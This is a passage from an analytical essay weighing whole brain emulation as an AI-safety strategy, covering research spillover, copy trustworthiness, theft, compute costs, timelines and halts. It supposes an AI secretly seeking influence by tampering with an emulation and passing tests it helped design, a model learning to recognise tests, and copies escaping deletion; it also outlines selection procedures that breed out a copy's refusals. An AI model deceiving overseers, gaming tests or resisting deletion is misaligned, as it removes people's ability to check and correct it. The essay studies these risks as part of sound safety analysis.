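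They also disagreed about how much acceleration to accept in return for progress on alignment. The author offered some deliberately rough numbers: shortening a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years wouldn't be worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. If each lost year lowers the chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points, as in the earlier model, two years cost 6 points. That is 60 times the gain, even if solving alignment guaranteed a good outcome. But the same assumption gives a break-even point of

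0.1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.033 years, or about 12 days

A map that made AI arrive less than 12 days sooner would be worth making for that 0.1%. Byrnes accepts that his preferred project might speed up AI a little, but he thinks the risk is low and that researchers are quite likely to learn something important about alignment from the map.

The author doubts that anyone can judge such cases reliably. Many people have promised a lot of safety in return for a little acceleration, and funders have often wrongly believed them. The author compares the situation to a used-car lot that probably has a good deal somewhere, but where a buyer who can't tell which car it is should shop elsewhere.

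Byrnes called this an overreaction. He said researchers should treat accelerating AI development as a serious harm, but not one that outweighs every possible benefit. He pointed out that a mathematical paper the author had co-written would fail a standard that allowed no acceleration. The author agreed, and said the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

Some of Byrnes's remarks support the author's caution. He thinks almost everyone doing the most dangerous kind of AI research already describes it as good for safety, and most of them sincerely believe it. If experts can fool themselves this easily, a funder will find it hard to tell a safe wiring project from a harmful one. But the same difficulty applies to other safety research, and refusing to fund any of it would also have drawbacks.

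The author also objected that even if studying rewards is safe, as Byrnes argues, it may be safe because it avoids the central question of how intelligence works. In that case, it may not explain what a very intelligent mind will want after thinking about its own values and changing itself. Byrnes replied that people hand the world to each new generation without solving this problem. The author answered that the next generation will have human values because it is human, and that giving such values to a newly designed mind is a different task.

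### Probes inside a living brain

Eth looks for a technology that would speed up emulation more than it speeds up brain-like AI, and he doesn't propose withholding anything. He pictures the safety of different AIs as a J-shaped curve, with similarity to a human brain on the horizontal axis. Safety falls at first, because a system gets messier and harder to align as it becomes more brain-like. Close to a true copy, safety rises steeply, because the system starts to have human values. Eth puts brain-like AI in the dip, where the danger is greatest.

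Eth prefers emulation to AI designed from scratch, even though emulations would probably build such AI later. He thinks emulated researchers would handle that step better than biological ones because they could think faster. He also expects mistakes with emulations to be easier to correct. The world already contains billions of minds with human-level intelligence, and none has taken over. The brain's messy design should also make an emulation slow to improve itself, which would give people time to stop a dangerous one.

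Eth thinks brain-like AI needs fast computers and a conceptual understanding of how brains process information, while emulation needs more computing power and knowledge of finer details. He doubts anyone can get those details without nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would work inside a living brain. Electron microscopes show structure but not activity, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes that record from inside single cells can follow only a few cells at a time. Eth wants probes that could monitor every neuron in a large circuit and track many different chemicals at once. Nobody has built them, and Eth does not say what they would be made of.

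He accepts that the probes would also help people build brain-like AI, and might help it overtake AI designed from scratch. But he expects emulation and brain-like AI to arrive close together because they need similar knowledge, while AI designed from scratch may come much earlier or much later than both. A small shift is therefore more likely to change which of the first two arrives first than to put brain-like AI ahead of AI designed from scratch. Suppose brain-like AI would arrive in 40 years and emulation in 42, and probes bring these forward to 37 and 36. If AI designed from scratch would take 60 years, the probes cause emulation to arrive first instead of brain-like AI. If it would take 20 years, it arrives first with or without the probes.

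This argument works only if probes help emulation more than they help brain-like AI. Eth thinks they do, because developers of brain-like AI can work from general principles and invent whatever is missing. But probes that follow a living circuit would also show how it changes as the animal learns. By Byrnes's standard, that makes them more dangerous than wiring maps, which he favours partly because they show only what a brain has already learned. A funder could reduce this risk by using the probes mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but once the probes were on sale, other laboratories would use them in the cortex too.

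Eth's advice also depends on assumptions about other researchers. He thinks that far more people work on neuroscience in general than on probes, so one more person can make a bigger difference by working on probes than by trying to slow everyone else down. He also fears that calls for restraint would mainly persuade careful researchers to leave, while less careful ones carried on. The net-harm essay is more hopeful that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could slow dangerous research considerably, and skeptical that careful people can do such research without others misusing it.

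## Would a faithful copy stay safe once it is running?

Suppose a team makes a perfect copy of a woman who seems trustworthy. The safety argument still depends on her actually being trustworthy, and on the copy staying that way in a life no human has ever lived. Other people might also alter the copy on purpose, or steal it.

### A good record under ordinary limits

In *Whole brain emulation*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton (2022) counts human motives as a possible advantage of emulations. But he adds that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel", and that human motives might not survive in an alien digital environment.

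A careful team wouldn't copy a cruel person, but even a decent person has earned their good record under limits, most of which emulation removes. An accountant who has never stolen anything has also had colleagues who might notice a theft, a boss who could sack her, and only one body. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a single upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. Nobody has seen how a decent person behaves with that much power.

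Running the copy at high speed also means trusting her for far longer than the evidence covers. A volunteer aged 45 has perhaps 25 years of adult conduct to examine. The 4,000 subjective years in Salamon's arms-race example are 160 times as long. Even if the copy's values changed no faster than an ordinary adult's, they might end up very different from the volunteer's.

She would also be lonely. At 1,000 times human speed, a ten-minute phone call with her brother would take up a week of her time. She could slow down to talk to him, but if she spent one hour of each subjective day at human speed, that day would take

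1 hour + (23 hours ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.02 hours

by the clock. She would then live through only about 23 days per calendar day instead of 1,000. The company of other emulations would avoid this cost, and a few dozen might be enough, since people lived in small bands for most of human history. But a group that talks mainly to itself for centuries may come to want things that nobody outside it wants.

Copying could change how people feel about risk. Salamon suggested that emulations might be more careful than ordinary people because they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one radical technological change. Shulman's 2010 paper gives a reason to expect the opposite from groups of copies that don't mind deletion. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would see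 a 90% chance of death, but the group of copies would regard its losses as routine because it could replace them from saved files as it built new hardware.

The first volunteers may be unusual too. If scanning destroys the brain, it will attract people willing to take large risks. A team could instead scan people who had arranged to have their brains preserved after death, but it couldn't interview them first.

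### Choosing, resetting and watching the copies

Defenders of emulation can reply that no copy has to live for 4,000 years. A team could save her on a good day, let a copy work for a week, delete it, and start again from the saved file. Four thousand years of work would then be split into about 209,000 weeks, each worked by a copy with the motives the testers had examined. Shulman proposed short working lives to stop copies' values from drifting apart.

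The drawback is that each copy forgets what it learned. Shulman suggests saving a new version once a copy has learned what a job requires. But the new version is a slightly different person, so the testers would have to examine her again.

The copy also has to accept being deleted. Shulman expects that copies who care about their own survival would rather escape, so the method works best with people who don't mind being deleted. As evidence that such people exist, he cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But choosing volunteers for this attitude may also select for the indifference to loss that makes his war example frightening.

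Copies of different people could watch each other. For a treaty between two states that distrust each other, Shulman proposes inspection teams that include copies loyal to each side. All members would see the same data, and any of them could raise the alarm. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide codes, and regular resets would stop them from taking secrets back to their own side. Mixed teams are a good safeguard against a weakness shared by 1,000 copies of one woman, because an argument that fools her may not fool a copy of someone else.

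The same arrangement could assign a loyal copy to watch each resident of a country. Shulman says it could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. The resets and inspections that restrain the copies don't restrain whoever controls the saved files.

### Breeding a better worker without a theory

Whoever controls the files could also change the copies. Byrnes's imagined file, which reproduces one kind adult and mostly breaks if anyone alters it, would prevent this. But an operator who knew what neurons and synapses do, and nothing about how they produce thought, could try the following:

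1. Choose a few hundred settings that each affect many cells, such as how strongly one type of receptor responds.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the emulation and change the settings slightly, at random, in each.
3. Give every copy the same day's work, and score how much it finishes and how often it objects to an order.
4. Delete all but the ten best.
5. Make 100 copies of each of those ten, change the settings at random again, and repeat.

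An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed does a day's work in 86 seconds. If each day's work improves output by 1%, output would double after 70 rounds, in less than two hours. At five times human speed, doubling would take two weeks. Both figures assume that the operator can run 1,000 copies at once and that the improvements continue.

Shulman describes experiments of this kind, in which operators change the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. He expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but operators can delete the failures and need only a rare success. They could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies. Since each failure may be a damaged person, this work would tend to attract people who aren't troubled by that.

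The procedure keeps the versions that score best on whatever the operator measures. The honest woman sometimes refuses an order, for example to falsify an invoice. Her refusal lowers her score, so the surviving versions are less inclined to refuse. This can remove her honesty without anyone having to find it in the file. At a workshop described in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the investor Jaan Tallinn raised the possibility of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, and asked what would happen if giving up some humanity brought an advantage. Salamon had warned that edited brains could become "inhuman fast".

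Competition would make such changes hard to refuse. If emulations become cheap enough to do most jobs, Shulman expects wages to fall until they barely cover hardware costs. Even a modest gain in productivity would then let one line of copies outbid the others for computers. An owner who refused a change because it might cause insanity or alter the copies' values could go out of business.

### Would the file break?

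Byrnes may be right about only some changes. Random edits to the file would probably do damage, as they would in any complicated program. But changing one type of receptor throughout the brain is more like giving someone a drug, and people remain themselves on many drugs. The lobster models also suggest that many variations on a working circuit can work, since very different settings produced a realistic rhythm. And people bred obedient dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

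An argument from evolution supports Byrnes's side. If a small chemical change could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have spread already. But an emulation doesn't need to find food, fight infections or raise children, so an operator can accept drawbacks that would have kept a change from spreading among people. The argument is even weaker for changes that increase obedience to an employer, because there was no selection pressure to maximise such obedience.

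Researchers could test this by varying a few hundred settings at random in a faithful mouse emulation, then counting how many of the altered mice can still learn a maze and how many learn it faster. If one change in a billion helps, Byrnes's hope is nearly right, but if one in a thousand does, the procedure above would probably work.

It also depends on how long the operator needs to score a trait. One day is enough to count finished invoices, and obedience is much quicker to score than a scientist's originality, which might take years of subjective time per round to judge. Over those years, other emulations running at the same speed would have time to notice and intervene.

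Some improvements may be impossible to make by trial and error. Byrnes worries about someone giving an emulation ten times as many cortical neurons, but this would require many coordinated changes to the brain's structure. An unreadable file may therefore protect fairly well against the sudden creation of a superhuman mind, but poorly against someone who wants a tireless servant.

Some developers might not wait for a faithful copy. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warns that early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers had gradually altered to work better. A business or state that waited for trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous competitive advantage. He suggests shortening the wait by having untrusted emulations help develop trustworthy ones under human supervision.

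Human supervision would slow the emulations' work considerably. At 100 times human speed, an emulation does ten hours of work in six minutes. If a human then needs an hour to check the work before the emulation can continue, those ten hours of work take 66 minutes, which is about nine times human speed. Shulman argues that the speed-up could still be large.

### When the emulation changes itself

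The honest woman might want to alter her own file, perhaps to concentrate better or to stop grieving for the life she left behind. Shulman points out that even a selfish person would have a reason to alter her copies. Suppose A makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B cares only about B, and C only about C, they may work against each other. A gets more of what she wants if she alters them to care equally about one another.

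She would presumably refuse any change that she knew would make her cruel, but she can't foresee what every change will do. Making someone much smarter is a far larger intervention than the minor chemical changes that already affect personality, according to the 2026 memo on doubts about the value of emulation. The effects would probably also be harder to interpret, according to the memo, than those of changes to an artificial system.

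After each change to the emulation, a slightly different person decides on the next one. If every round preserved 99% of what made the original trustworthy, only about 37% would remain after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Giving an unaltered copy a veto over changes would be a sensible precaution, although the copy might not be able to follow the reasoning of a much cleverer successor. Long gaps between changes would also help, by giving each version time to work out how to make the next change more safely. Eventually one version might know how to improve itself with almost no further drift. The outcome would then depend on how much had already gone wrong.

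But an emulation that pauses may fall behind one that doesn't. Slow, careful self-improvement therefore requires either an agreement among everyone who can alter an emulation or a single owner with no competitors.

### Stealing a person and the computers to run her

A thief who copies an emulation leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice. Someone who steals the design of a nuclear bomb still has to find uranium, but someone who steals an emulation needs only computers to run it, and may be able to take those over too.

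In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) looked for predictable features of the technology that could make it catastrophic, and for policies that could make it safer. They think the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

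Buying or renting enough hardware to run a million more emulated workers takes time and attracts attention. If computers are insecure, a government or a group of emulations could instead break into data centres and start a million copies almost immediately. A rival that feared this might attack first.

Her good character would give limited protection against a thief. She might refuse to work for him, but he could reload her and try a thousand different lies, or breed a version that didn't refuse. Wide use would also make theft more likely. If 100 data centres each hold her file, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is

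1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Shulman expects the temptation to be greater than for any existing software, because emulated workers would make up a much larger share of business costs.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively argue for developing emulation with open scientific methods and free, open-source software. Their argument assumes that people can keep the computers that run emulations secure. They think some arguments support this assumption, but they accept that openness may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

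Open development would let outsiders look for faults in the software and make it harder for one group to be the only owner of emulations, and it doesn't require publishing anyone's brain scan. But secure computers don't prevent spillover, because an AI developer can read a published method without breaking into anything. People who think spillover is the main danger could accept everything Eckersley and Sandberg say about security and still want the research kept secret.

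Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. For example, the breeding procedure would take two weeks on slow hardware and two hours on fast hardware. Computers have become much faster since 2014, so by this reasoning some of the advantage of an early start is already gone.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, though they call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Their reason is that the world would start with a larger population of emulations, which would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate. Byrnes values ignorance for a different reason, which is that it would make the file hard to alter.

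### An emulated person or a trained model?

Hilton thinks emulations could be easier to understand than other AI because people have long experience of human minds. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* says that people know roughly how human minds work, or at least recognise the signs that something is seriously wrong. Supervisors could look for resentment, exhaustion or delusions of grandeur in a copy of a person, whereas they have only a few years' experience of how language models go wrong.

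A company can put a language model through millions of tests, study its internal activity, and retrain it when it misbehaves. The 2026 memo argues that emulations are not clearly more trustworthy than language models, because developers can see much more of what happens inside language models and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing them. It also expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in such unusual circumstances.

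An emulation's owner could record every number in it, just as a model's owner can, so being able to see inside is less of an advantage for the model than it seems. The model's advantage comes from the tools and experience that researchers have built up, and they could build up the same for emulations.

Retraining is an advantage, but an uncertain one. If a model lies during a test, its developers can train it until it stops, though it may have learned to recognise the test rather than to be honest. If the copied woman lies, her builders can correct her only by persuading or altering her. Each alteration makes her life history weaker evidence of what she will do next.

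The best answer to the memo is that in situations nobody has tested, a faithful copy would still use the mental processes behind the woman's past conduct, while a trained model may not respond as any person would. Billions of people have also shown how minds like hers respond to new jobs, bereavement and temptation, which is a kind of evidence that tests of a model don't supply. The copy's response to something new should therefore be human, though not necessarily good.

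But the evidence covers only conditions that resemble ordinary human life. It is strong for an unaltered copy who works alongside colleagues for a week at about human speed, but weak for one who has spent 500 subjective years alone or who comes from 70 rounds of selection.

Within those limits, she could help check a model's work, because she would probably make different mistakes. If she and the model each miss 10% of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. A second copy of the model might miss nearly the same 10%.

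A living person could do this checking too, and she has no file that someone could steal or edit. The main advantages of emulations over living people are that they can run faster and in greater numbers. But the more their owners speed them up or copy them, the less the copies' lives resemble the life in which the original person earned her good record.

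## Does the argument matter if powerful AI comes before emulation?

An emulation can make the arrival of powerful AI safer only if it exists by then. Most recent forecasts put powerful AI first, some by twenty years or more. The argument could still apply if people halted AI development long enough to finish an emulation, or if powerful AI built one.

### Forecasts for emulation

On optimistic assumptions, Schons thinks the first convincing emulation of a human brain could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, provided somebody first succeeds with an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly. That first step could take three to eight years. But he thinks the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years, which would push it to between the late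 2060s and the late 2090s.

His budget assumes that prices will keep falling. At today's prices for microscopes and data storage, he estimates that the first complete human wiring map would cost about $100 billion, which is more than he expects the whole emulation to cost. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, but estimates of what it would take have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, reported that it could take up to 17 years, and that paying people to correct the software's tracing mistakes would cost $7–21 billion. By 2026 Schons thought it could be done in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better tissue preparation, coloured labels for neurons and more accurate software.

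An older forecast by Sandberg, which *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports, has a median of 2064.

### Forecasts for powerful AI

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) work with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios about AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

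Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from this and other data in several ways, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model. Their models can therefore be badly wrong, although this time they underestimated the speed-up.

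In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

The main dissent comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. Its demanding standard required AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. The experts' two answers together imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

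If these experts are right, Schons's emulation has a real chance of coming first. But they answered before METR's estimate appeared, and their short-term forecasts already seem to underestimate AI progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

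Schons's date is also for a generic human brain, and he considers a copy of a particular person more speculative still.

### What one copy would cost to run

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the memo by a sceptic of emulation, also estimates what a finished copy would need. The news aggregator Pulse Augur identifies the memo's author only as djbinder, a username on the forum LessWrong. Much of the working for this estimate, as for the spillover estimate, is in the memo's rough appendices.

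A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. A simple program would update every one of them 10,000 times for each second of brain time, which would take at least 400,000 chips of the H100 class, a common type of AI chip. But neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so almost all of those updates change nothing. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, memory becomes the main limit. The chips have to hold about 3.5 petabytes of data on the synapses, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes:

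3,500,000 GB ÷ 80 GB ≈ 44,000 chips

The memo rounds this to 40,000 chips for its pessimistic estimate. Its central estimate is 20,000 and its optimistic one is 10,000. The two lower estimates assume that builders can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain model. At $2 per chip per hour, a copy running at human speed or somewhat faster would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with a central estimate of $40,000. Builders who don't know which synapses matter would have trouble deleting any safely, so a black-box emulation would probably cost close to $80,000 an hour.

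The memo also gives a limit on how fast a copy can run. The program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish each step and exchange signals before the next one begins. At N times human speed, they have 100/N microseconds per step. In the central estimate, each chip needs about 11 microseconds just to update its share of the neurons.

| Speed | Time per step | Subjective years from a four-year lead | Can 20,000 chips keep up? |
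|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 4 | Yes |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 20 | Yes, with 9 microseconds left for communication |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | 40 | No, updating the neurons takes longer |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | 400 | No, one message and its reply take about as long |
| 1,000× | 0.1 microseconds | 4,000 | No |

At five times human speed, Salamon's 4,000 subjective years become 20. If the team spends three years of its lead scanning and checking, only five subjective years are left. More chips would shorten the 11 microseconds, but they wouldn't make messages travel faster, so money alone can't get this design to 1,000 times human speed.

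Running one copy for the four-year lead would cost about $1.4 billion, or $8,000 for each hour the copy experiences. That is 40 times the hourly cost the memo assumes for a senior professional. The same chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

Running many copies would be even harder. The memo estimates that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so 1,000 emulations would take half of them. At five times human speed, those 1,000 copies would need about seven months to finish the 3,000 years of trials, compared with just over a day at 1,000 times human speed. The seven months of computing would cost roughly $210 billion.

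High costs would also prevent some of the misuse that makes emulation dangerous. A thief with a stolen file would need 20,000 chips to run it at a useful speed, and nobody could quietly start a million copies.

Chips designed for brain models, or a smaller network trained to imitate the emulation, could change these limits. The memo cites an estimate by Carlsmith that reproducing the brain's cognitive work might take about a thousandth of the computing power. If the cost fell in proportion, a copy would cost about $40 an hour, less than a human professional. According to the memo, this kind of imitation could probably capture a person's next few seconds, but it is much less certain that it could capture months or years. It would also make the copy a trained model, so there would be less reason to think it had the original person's character.

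### Why emulation would still take a year after powerful AI

Powerful AI could design the experiments, trace the neurons and write the software. Somebody, or some robot, would still have to grow cells and cut up brains. The memo divides the remaining work into three stages, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Work out how neurons change over time, which takes 3 to 12 months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want at least two batches, one to find the rules and one to check them.
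2. Scan and emulate at least one mouse, then compare it with a real one, which takes 2 to 4 months.
3. Scan a human brain and reconstruct it, which takes another 2 to 4 months.

The total is 7 to 20 months. The author considers about six months very optimistic and more than a year more realistic. The memo's summary has a more pessimistic estimate of several years.

The first stage is the hardest to predict because nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron. If a million measurements are enough, they would cost about $100 million. A hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion and might take more than a year. AI could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse and avoid some of the waiting. Simulation currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, but better AI might find much cheaper ways to do it.

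The scan depends on equipment that doesn't exist yet. The memo estimates that 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, and that a three-month scan would need four times as many. Both estimates assume that engineers can combine the fast optics of one kind of microscope with a tissue-swelling method developed for another. At the speed researchers have reached with this method, a one-year scan would need about 900,000 microscopes.

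A team might also scan the wrong features of the brain. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Although 70.5% agreed that long-term memory is stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, there was no clear consensus on which specific features matter or at what scale. If a scan misses one of those features, the team can't scan the same brain again.

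Careful testing would add more time. An emulation running at five times human speed would need more than a month to live through a six-month test, and the team would have to repeat the test after each important correction. A cautious team might also want to emulate monkeys before people.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the work dramatically, because it consists of dozens of steps in sequence and many of them are physical. Suppose a 20-year project includes five years of physical work, and AI does everything else 100 times faster:

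5 + (15 ÷ 100) ≈ 5.2 years

Even infinitely fast thinking would save only another two months. The memo's one-year figure therefore requires almost all the physical work to fit into a year, with thousands of machines working in parallel.

A year might be too long. In one model that Lifland and colleagues use, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027 if AI can keep speeding up its own development through better software alone. In that case, an emulation would arrive after the time when its help mattered most.

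### Emulation during an agreed halt

Governments could give emulation more time by halting or slowing AI development. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

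*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposed slowdown that would not stop all AI. Under the plan, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI would presumably be available for brain research too, so the emulation might take a few years instead of decades.

To estimate whether a halt would last long enough, the memo assumes that it has the same chance of collapsing every month. If the emulation takes T years and halts of this kind last L years on average, the chance that the halt is still in force when the emulation is ready is

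e^(−T/L)

| Average length of a halt | Emulation takes 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 10 years | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 30 years | 97% | 85% | 51% |

The one-year column assumes that powerful AI already exists and that people may use it for neuroscience. If a halt stopped AI before that point, Schons's estimate would be more relevant, and even a halt expected to last ten years would probably collapse too soon.

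The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that geopolitics would then permit a halt, for a combined chance of 1%. If both held, having emulations before the halt collapsed would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an estimate the memo calls generous. An emulation that was certain to be ready in time would therefore lower the overall chance of catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points (1% × 10).

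The memo's figure for spending $100 million now is far lower, at 0.0003 points, because the money would make the emulation ready only about nine days sooner. Those nine days matter only if the halt happens to collapse during them. The chance of that is at most 0.9%, and the author uses 0.3%:

1% × 0.3% × 10 points = 0.0003 points

Both of the 10% figures are guesses. Raising the second, the chance of a halt, to 50% would increase the result only to 0.0015 points. Someone might raise it because several prominent researchers now want a halt: Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano has also called for a pause. The nine-day figure matters more. The author assumes that everything the field achieves before powerful AI arrives will save between two weeks and three months afterwards, because AI could quickly redo most of it. That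 estimate may be too low if early experiments on animals show which features a scan has to record, since a mistake about that could delay the work by a year or more.

The estimate also ignores the risk that emulation research could shorten the halt. An emulation project would produce partial emulations and knowledge about how brains learn. Inspectors could enforce a halt by watching large data centres, but a brain-like learning method that needed only a few chips would be hard to detect. If the research made halts last five years on average instead of ten, the chance of finishing a five-year emulation project before the halt ended would fall from 61% to 37%.

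A long halt also makes fast copies less necessary. Living researchers would have ten years to work on AI safety at about $200 an hour, and governments could hire thousands of them for the price of one emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that an emulation could make itself more intelligent and then prevent AI from killing everyone, which living people couldn't do. But the emulation would have to alter itself repeatedly, and the reason to trust it was that it had the unaltered character of the person it was copied from.

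### Emulations that AI builds

If AI development isn't halted, powerful AI might build the emulation itself. People might still want an emulation to help control later AI. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* compares uploading to OpenAI's Superalignment proposal to build an automated alignment researcher, and thinks a copy of a human might offer a better guarantee of good values than a language model.

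If powerful AI comes first, the objections about spillover are much weaker, because AI developers would already have powerful AI. The emulation's human owners also would not need to understand how minds work, because an AI could work out the plasticity rules, fit the model to the scan, run the tests and give them an emulation that no human understood.

The evidence on validation suggests, though none of these works makes the inference, that the owners' trust in the emulation would depend on their trust in the AI that built and checked it. Suppose they ask an AI to copy the honest woman, and the AI secretly wants more influence. It could preserve her memories and sense of humour but make her slightly readier to accept advice from AI. Her husband would still recognise her, and she might pass every test, especially if the AI had helped to design them. Owners who didn't know how minds work would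 be unlikely to find the change among trillions of numbers.

Leaving aside honest mistakes, the risk is roughly

chance of a corrupted copy = chance that the AI tampers × chance that nobody notices

If there is a 10% chance that the AI would tamper with the emulation, and people would miss half of such changes, the risk of undetected tampering is 5%. If people can't check anything for themselves, the risk is 10%, so the emulation is no more trustworthy than the AI that built it.

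An emulation could still be useful if people trusted an AI with supervised laboratory work but not with power. They could limit the AI to tasks whose answers they can check, such as tracing neurons in artificial tissue with known wiring. They could also have AI systems from rival developers check one another, and keep some recordings of the woman's brain secret for a final test. These precautions would work less well if all the AI systems had the same faults or could cooperate. The owners could also have the AI teach them what the relevant circuits do so they could inspect the copy themselves, but then they would no longer be using the copy as a black box.
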